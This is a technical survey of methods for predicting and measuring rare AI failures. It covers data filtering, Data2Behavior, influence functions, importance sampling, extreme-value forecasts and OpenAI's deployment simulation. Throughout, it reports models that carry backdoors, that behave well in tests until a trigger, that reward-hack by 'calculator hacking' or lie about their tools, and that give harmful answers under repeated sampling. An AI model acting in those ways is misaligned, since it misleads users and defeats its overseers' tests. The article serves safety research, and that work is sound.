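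The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about weapons-relevant biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the test measures which facts a model knows, not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to learning the missing subject after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on it, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

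However, the filtered models could still use information in their prompts. They did well when each question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and an agent with web search could find such a text itself. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, did block these answers. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

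The team also added false biology documents to try to teach the model wrong answers. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

It isn't clear how well filtering protects specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes.

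Filtering training data works best when experts can say beforehand which subjects are dangerous. A filter based on a list of biology terms would not catch insecure code or a preference hidden in numbers.

### Data2Behavior: predicting a change without training

The most direct way to learn what a dataset does is to train a model on it and test the result. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to skip the training. They call the task Data2Behavior, and their method has four steps:

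1. Run the original model on each example in the dataset and record its activations at the last token.
2. Average these activations over all the examples, separately for each layer of the network.
3. Ask the original model test questions while adding this average to its activations.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour, and use that rate as the prediction.

The third step replaces the activation a at each layer with a + α × h, where h is the average for that layer and α sets how strongly it is added. The average is meant to contain whatever the examples have in common, including any faint trace of a bias.

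The team tested this on datasets that looked harmless but carried a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. A keyword search detected nothing. Neither did GPT-4o, even though its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. For the model Qwen3-14B, the new method gave these results:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | Actual, after training |
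|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are good. For Reagan, the method predicted an increase of about 13 points, but the actual increase was 89. For New York, it predicted an increase, but the preference almost vanished. All four predicted increases lie between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. Predicting a ten-point increase every time would have given almost as small an average error.

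The method had one success that such a guess would not. It predicted that ordinary control datasets would cause no notable change, which was correct for pandas, the UK and Reagan. For New York, however, the control data cut the preference to 0.8%, so the hidden bias probably didn't cause the fall, but the method failed to predict it in both cases.

The strength setting is another weakness. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as their prediction. In their appendix, they describe looking for the value that brings out the bias most while the model's output still makes sense, which favours predicting an increase. The prediction can also change sharply with the setting. In a test that averaged only four Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 17.6% at a strength of 2 and zero at a strength of 3, where the model tended to produce nonsense.

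The biased datasets also contained no ordinary examples. If only one example in 1,000 were biased, the average would mostly reflect the other 999, and the trace might be too weak to matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder and leave it for later work.

The method did no better at ranking safety risks. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. Of four datasets, the two containing code raised this rate the most, to 47.9% after training on secure code and 45.4% after training on insecure code. The method predicted that these two would raise it the least.

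However, the method is faster than training. For the panda data, it took seven and a half minutes on one graphics processor, while training took 42 minutes. At that scale, a developer can easily do a trial training run and measure the model's behaviour instead of estimating it. The time saved would matter more for a dataset that takes weeks to train on, but nobody has shown that the method works on such a dataset.

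### Other ways to predict side effects

Some other predictions have been more accurate, but on narrower questions. Li and colleagues predicted which prompts would bring out emergent misalignment by measuring, before training, how far each prompt's activations were from the average activations of the training prompts. The closer prompts later got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would be a perfect match). They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result for the network layer that worked best, so the method would probably be less accurate for a single prompt. Distance was also almost useless for predicting the effect of adding a few random tokens to the end of a question, which could change the answers greatly. A developer could use the method to choose which prompts to test, but not to conclude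 that an untested prompt is safe.

Blank and colleagues predicted which animal preferences would pass from a teacher model to a student through lists of numbers. They shifted the original model's activations and checked whether this changed its favourite animal. The size of the change predicted fairly well how strongly a student would pick up the preference. But they knew which animal the teacher had been told to love, which an auditor who found a list of numbers online would not know.

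*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing for one named preference can miss the effect. Two recent methods don't require naming the trait beforehand. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a program that searches for a written instruction reflecting the data's hidden trait. It recovered instructions related to flattery and to malicious behaviour from pairs of better and worse answers, a kind of data that can affect students built on different models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a simpler method, in which a language model reads a dataset and lists specific changes that training on it might cause. GPT-4o's failure to find the Reagan bias is a reason to be cautious about this method.

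### Describing a dataset with sparse autoencoders

A developer can also look for odd patterns in a dataset without first deciding what to look for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's activations down into many features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs, and only a few are active at a time. A language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

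The researchers pass each document through a "reader" model and record which of about 61,000 labelled features appear in it. They then look for pairs of features that often occur together even though their labels have little to do with each other. For example, dogs and tax fraud would be a more interesting pair than dogs and pets.

To test the method, researchers hid ten documents with strange combinations of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method found the combinations. A language model that read the same documents found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the documents.

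The method also found a real side effect in the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model. In a sample of 10,000 examples, the answers to certain maths questions contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers wrote new questions and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some programming questions, especially those with several parts and a named character. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training answers. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

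Comparing datasets with a language model alone cost two to eight times as much as with this method. The method would still take a lot of computing power to use on pretraining data, because it runs text through part of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, processing 260 billion tokens this way would take about as much computing power as training a model with 13 billion parameters on them. A developer would probably analyse only a sample, which could miss a small group of harmful documents.

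The features form nearly 1.9 billion possible pairs, so people still have to sort through the most suspicious ones. A pattern that matches no feature won't appear. This may be a particular problem for safety work, because the company that supplied the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence functions start from an output and estimate which training examples made it more likely. The obvious way to measure this is to remove one example, train the model again and see what changes, but repeating that for millions of examples would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

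influence of example z on output f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here f is usually the log-probability of the output. ∇f describes how f changes when each parameter changes slightly, and ∇L(z) does the same for the model's error on the training example z. H describes how the slopes of the training error change as the parameters change. A large positive result means giving the example more weight in training would make the output more likely.

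H has an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers approximate it. They also have to calculate ∇L(z) for every example they compare, which for a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training on it once. They usually narrow the search to likely candidates first, so they may miss an important example that looks unrelated to the output.

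In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential training examples often resembled the output in ideas rather than wording. For example, when a model wrote that it did not want people to shut it down, the most influential examples included science fiction about AI. Influence was usually spread over many examples, so removing the top few might not change a behaviour much.

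To trace a rare, severe failure to the training data, a developer needs an example of the harmful output. If the model has never produced one, the developer could write it themselves, but they would have to think of it first.

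## Estimating the rate of rare outputs in a finished model

A model's failures can be rare because the inputs that cause them are rare, as with a backdoor's trigger, or because the model answers a common input badly only once in thousands of attempts. Developers can estimate either kind of failure rate with far fewer tests than the rule of three would require, but only by making further assumptions about the model and its users.

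### The same question, asked 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers to one question vary in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 openly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five open models without any jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next word. The team then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness, and a grader model labelled them.

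| Model | Harmful when asked once | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times. The elicitation probability for most of these requests was therefore low but not zero, and someone determined to get a harmful answer could write a short program that keeps asking.

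With this many samples, even a small grader error rate matters. If the grader wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a model that always refused would still appear to fail on about 63% of the requests. The grader was probably more accurate than that. One false alarm in 50,000 refusals would explain all of Olmo's 17.9%, so the error rate on Olmo's refusals can't have been much higher. But other models word their refusals differently, so some of the 74% could still be grading errors.

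### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million ordinary samples. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The developer samples from a second model that gives harmful answers often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Let s(x) be the probability that the original, safe model gives answer x to a query, and u(x) the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The query's elicitation probability p is the total probability of all the harmful answers:

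p = Σ s(x) h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by u(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ u(x) × [s(x)/u(x)] × h(x)

This is the average value of h(x) × s(x)/u(x) over answers from the unsafe version. The developer can therefore draw k answers from that version and calculate

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ).

The ratio s(x)/u(x) is the answer's weight. Suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives half the time. Out of 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, about 500 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. These weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A thousand samples from the original model would probably have contained no harmful answers.

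To find the weight, the developer multiplies the probabilities each model assigns to every token of the answer. This requires access to those probabilities, and steering the model also requires access to its internal activations. A company has this access to its own models, but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions without retraining. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and calculated the difference between its average activations on the two groups. This difference is a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction from the activations while the model writes makes it refuse less often.

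### Why the choice of unsafe version matters

The ideal unsafe version would give only harmful answers, in the same relative proportions as the original model gives them. Every answer would then have a weight of exactly p, so one sample would be enough to find p. But nobody can build this version without knowing which answers are harmful and how likely the original model is to give each one.

A poor choice of unsafe version can make the estimate badly misleading. Suppose the original model gives unsafe instructions once in 10,000 answers, half of them bluntly and half after a disclaimer. The unsafe version gives blunt instructions in half its answers, but uses the disclaimer only once in 10,000. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples, the disclaimer never appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In most of the others, it appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is more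 than five times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct, even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. If the unsafe version never used the disclaimer, even the average would be too low.

Long answers make this worse because the weight is a product over the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by just 2% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 380 over 300 tokens. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but it also produces more answers that the original model would hardly ever write.

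The team therefore kept the unsafe version close to the original model in two ways. They blended its next-token probabilities with the original's, and could switch to the original after a set number of tokens. After the switch, both probabilities are the same, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight. They tried many combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests and used the one that came closest to the ideal.

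With these settings, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. The team checked its estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer if the rate were one in 10,000. It also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, so it would have missed large overestimates for those requests. Some of its estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible number of ordinary samples could confirm.

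The reduction in tests may also be too small for extremely rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion tests with no failures, and a twentyfold reduction would still leave 150 million.

In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend an unsafe version of the model with the original in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. For example, a blend that is 60% original might comply 10% of the time, a 70% blend 1% of the time, and an 80% blend 0.1% of the time. The rate falls tenfold with each 10-point increase, so the original should comply about once in 100,000 times.

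They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests it had refused 100 times out of 100, to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling in their comparison used a fully unsafe version of the model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues found important. The test also measured how well the method separates riskier requests from safer ones, which is easier than estimating each rate correctly. They observed the straight-line trend in one model and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

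### From one query to the worst of 100,000

Even when the estimated rate for one query is accurate, the rate for a similar query can be very different. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. Small changes in wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst of its 25 rewrites, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently".

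A developer who can test only 1,000 queries therefore has to estimate how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
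2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. With 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the top 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

If n is the number of queries, the line has the form

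score = c + d × log n,

where c and d come from the fit. In terms of p, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p is 6 for the more common query and 4 for the rarer one, so it has shrunk by a third. Extending the pattern gives:

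| Query | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

None of the 1,000 test queries would look alarming, but the worst of 100,000 should produce a failure about once in 60 attempts. The second logarithm in the score keeps the forecast probability below 100%. A straight line fitted to log p would reach 100% at the top 1 in 100,000 queries and exceed it for rarer ones.

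The forecast is sensitive to measurement errors. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to about 0.03%. A tenfold error in one measurement would therefore cause a fiftyfold error in the forecast. Using ten points instead of two helps, but all ten come from the same small set of queries.

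The theory doesn't guarantee a straight line either. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives the straight line. They argue for this by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, but the performance of their forecasts is stronger evidence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

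Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a model to write up to 100,000 questions about each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they measured the probability that the model would give one particular sentence of harmful instructions, which takes a single calculation instead of thousands of samples.

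The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. But it is still too low too often for a developer to treat the forecast as an upper limit.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Larger test sets reduced the error.

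A model is much less likely to produce one particular harmful sentence than to give some harmful answer, since the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's rate would exceed 50%. They also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, where the input that varied was the developer's instructions to the model.

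Importance sampling could improve the input to these forecasts by estimating the rate of all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tried this with their 7,725 rewritten requests, using a random 30% to predict the worst rates in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because both groups contained rewrites of the same requests and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

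Neither study forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion messages a day is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think their method should extend smoothly to that scale, but checking this would take billions of test queries.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

An outsider may only be able to send prompts to a model and read its answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes RARETRAP, a method for this situation. It uses sequential rare-event simulation, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones.

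The researchers used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, writes more than 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that a tenth of the answers were longer than 878 tokens. They then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping a changed prompt only if its answer was still longer than 878 tokens, until they had a new group of 1,000. A tenth of the answers in this group were longer than 1,719 tokens. In the next group, a tenth were longer than 8,118 tokens, and in the last, 33.5% passed 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives the probability for the original prompts:

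0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The estimated rate is about one in 3,000, and estimating it took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In four other comparisons, the method's average estimates agreed with ordinary sampling. The researchers don't claim that the method is this accurate for much rarer events.

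These rates apply only to the prompts in the experiment, which were very unusual. A small "surrogate" model's vocabulary determined which tokens were likely to appear together, and each prompt was a string of 40 of those tokens. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, wrote more than 20,000 tokens in reply to each of the first 200 prompts, which it surely doesn't do with ordinary questions. Changing the surrogate could change the estimate up to a hundredfold. For one Nvidia model, the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. The paper therefore presents its results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as an estimate of how often they fail in use.

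The method also works only for failures that come in degrees. An answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but a correct dose of medicine isn't necessarily a step towards a lethal one. A grader could score how dangerous each answer is instead of labelling it dangerous or safe, but this helps only if slightly dangerous answers lie close to very dangerous ones.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also used a graded measure, but to study rare answers to a single prompt. They looked for unusually difficult text from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Their program cut a story at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured harder text. They then reweighted the results, as in importance sampling, to estimate the probability of such stories under normal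 use. They didn't need an unsafe version of the model, but the experiment took about a billion tokens, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large model with a practical amount of compute.

### The grader

All these methods need a grader, and importance sampling can magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model's true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, and the unsafe version refuses half the time. A refusal then has a weight of about 2, because the original model refuses about twice as often. If the grader wrongly labels one refusal in 1,000 samples as harmful, the mistake adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. The developer should therefore check by hand any answer that is labeled harmful and has a large weight, and there will usually be few of these.

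Failures that the grader misses are harder to fix. If a grader never recognises a certain kind of harm, the estimate for that harm will be zero, however many answers the developer samples. Simple graders can also count harmless answers as failures. For example, the keyword check that Jones and colleagues used would count a safety warning as a failure if it named the dangerous ingredient.

### The inputs

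A model's failure rate over many inputs depends on which inputs people use, and none of these studies drew its queries from real use. Jones and colleagues had a model write their queries, and assumed that queries after release would come from the same source as the test queries. They point out that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it, but they didn't test the effect of either.

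Pernice and Aranguri add that the straight line may depend more on how much a dataset's prompts differ from each other than on the model. If so, a forecast based on one dataset could be wrong for another, even with the same model. Using real conversations would help, and some developers now replay them before a release, but old conversations don't contain the questions people will ask later.

### Why a backdoor breaks the forecast

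The extreme value forecast also assumes a smooth tail, in which the worst queries seen in testing are milder versions of the worst ones to come. This is plausible for harmful requests, since some wordings work slightly better than others. The assumption does not hold for a backdoor if the model behaves normally without the trigger and fails almost every time with it, because such a backdoor has no milder versions.

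Suppose one query in ten million contains the trigger. In a test of 1,000 ordinary queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 100 billion and the 10th-highest is one in a trillion. Extending the line to ten million queries predicts a highest probability of about one in 60 million. This may be an excellent forecast for queries without the trigger. But ten million queries have a 63% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and the model will almost certainly fail on that query. Testing 100,000 queries instead of 1,000 would make the line more precise, but the forecast would still miss this risk unless one of the tested queries happened to contain the trigger.

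The other methods have similar problems. Importance sampling can estimate how often a query fails, but the estimate doesn't reveal the failure the trigger causes if the query lacks the trigger, and ordinary sampling finds that failure immediately if the query contains it. Sequential simulation could reach the trigger step by step only if parts of the trigger had some effect, and Souly and colleagues found that clean training can remove these partial effects.

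The forecast could fail in the same way for models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their fine-tuning data, even though nobody planted that behavior.

### Estimating risk without finding a bad input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wants to estimate the risk of catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. One reason is that a model might deliberately behave well during tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling its answers before then would show nothing wrong, but the model would already contain the mechanism that recognises the year.

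The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the idea with a model whose output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. Suppose researchers find an internal feature behind each of the 20, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. This is far too small to measure by sampling, but researchers could calculate it without seeing a catastrophic input.

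The simple calculation assumes that the 20 features are independent. If they always switch on together, the probability is one in 100. A model that deliberately decides to cause harm might well switch them on together, so the calculation could fail in exactly the case that worries the Center most. The Center argues that the estimate doesn't have to be precise. A catastrophic plan is too complex to arise by accident, so a method would only have to detect that the model chooses one under some conditions.

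One way to estimate the rate of rare outputs is to follow probabilities through the network instead of individual inputs. The researchers start with a description of all likely inputs, such as their average and how they vary together. They then calculate the corresponding description for each layer's activations in turn, until they reach the output. They also need a "catastrophe detector", a program that recognises catastrophic outputs and can be treated as part of the network. The Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one that is good enough.

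### Early tests of the idea

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared a method inspired by these ideas with importance sampling. Both methods estimated how often a random input would make a small language model choose a particular rare token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which gives only about four occurrences at the lowest rates, so those measurements are rough.

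Here the randomness is in the inputs, so importance sampling means searching for inputs that produce the token and then reweighting them. The alternative splits each input's activations into one part that favours the token and another that contains everything else, then combines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

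Importance sampling did better. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, someone involved in the Center's work calls this a negative but not conclusive result for its agenda.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison and got results more favorable to the activation method. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had hidden this problem by adjusting all their estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. A developer who doesn't know the true probabilities couldn't make that adjustment. The activation method never gave zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't.

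The paper also tested a new method that moves through activations in steps, much as RARETRAP moves through prompts. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It generally scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, the older activation method scored best because it tended to overestimate. A developer estimating the rate of a catastrophic failure might therefore reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

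The Center's approach has since had a clearer success on a much simpler problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of basic neural networks, with four hidden layers of 256 units, without running any inputs through them. With the same amount of computing, their method beat ordinary sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which would be useful to a developer worried about catastrophes.

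But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. With random weights, the activations also stay close to bell curves, so a few numbers describe them well. Training adds structure that such a description can miss, such as a backdoor. A useful next test would be to plant a backdoor in a small trained network and see whether the method detects it without the trigger.

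## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

In June 2026, OpenAI published a study in which researchers forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then counted how often it did. They used the new model to replay real conversations, so they didn't have to guess what people would ask. The forecasts were usually right about whether a behaviour would become more or less common, but some of the forecast rates were badly wrong.

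### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, removing the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
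4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grader for each. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If 20 of 200,000 replayed conversations end in a threat, for example, the forecast for threats is 10 per 100,000 replies.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone planning serious harm might well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample may contain too few of the worst requests.

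The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved unacceptable content, such as extremist propaganda or unsafe answers about self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The same graders produced the forecasts and the later counts, so a forecast can look accurate even if the graders miss some of the harm.

The team preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts, recording them and the scoring rules before seeing the outcomes. It registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

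### Which way the rates moved

OpenAI already had a test made of hard prompts, real ones that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether this test or the simulation better predicted which behaviours would become more common. They concentrated on the 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

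Thirteen cases are not many, and the difference comes from five of them. Three of the five concern extremism, where no model had failed on any of the hard prompts, so those prompts could not show a change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the hard prompts. The extremism cases still count somewhat in the simulation's favor, because a test that every model passes doesn't help compare models.

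The hard prompts covered only nine of the 20 categories. Across all 20, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these larger changes 84% of the time.

### How close the forecasts were

Across all the models, the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

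| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. For harassment and fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation's forecasts.

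The team had preregistered the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat this assumption overall, and they did not. If a share k of real replies shows a behaviour and the forecast share is p, the forecast's score is

−[k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p)],

where a lower score is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common behaviours dominate this average. The excellent forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor one for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap. Extremism, the rarest behaviour in the table, hardly affected the result, so the test says little about rare failures either way.

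Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 others. Large changes matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates did change.

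The simulation did better against the hard prompts, predicting the rate more closely in 6 of 9 categories, and its average advantage was just significant at the 5% level. However, after seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The team reports the corrected results but no longer treats the comparison with the hard prompts as a confirmed prediction.

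### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and then acts as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. The harm is usually small, but users may trust an answer more because they think the model looked something up.

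Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been tracking it. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, its automated search found the behaviour, even though the older model's conversations had not contained it. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release. This is the study's only example of finding a new kind of misbehaviour, and it was an easy one because it was GPT-5.1's most common form of misalignment.

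For GPT-5.4, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low. It was based on about three cases in a simulation of about 200,000 conversations. At the real rate, the simulation should have produced about 70 cases, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model. The model and conversations now matched real use, so a large difference from the real rate had to come from the artificial setting. The team then measured how much the change in conversations mattered by comparing this result with the original forecast, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations.

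The two errors multiply, so they can partly cancel if one raises the estimate and the other lowers it. In a perfectly realistic setting, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the artificial setting must therefore account for a factor of at least eight.

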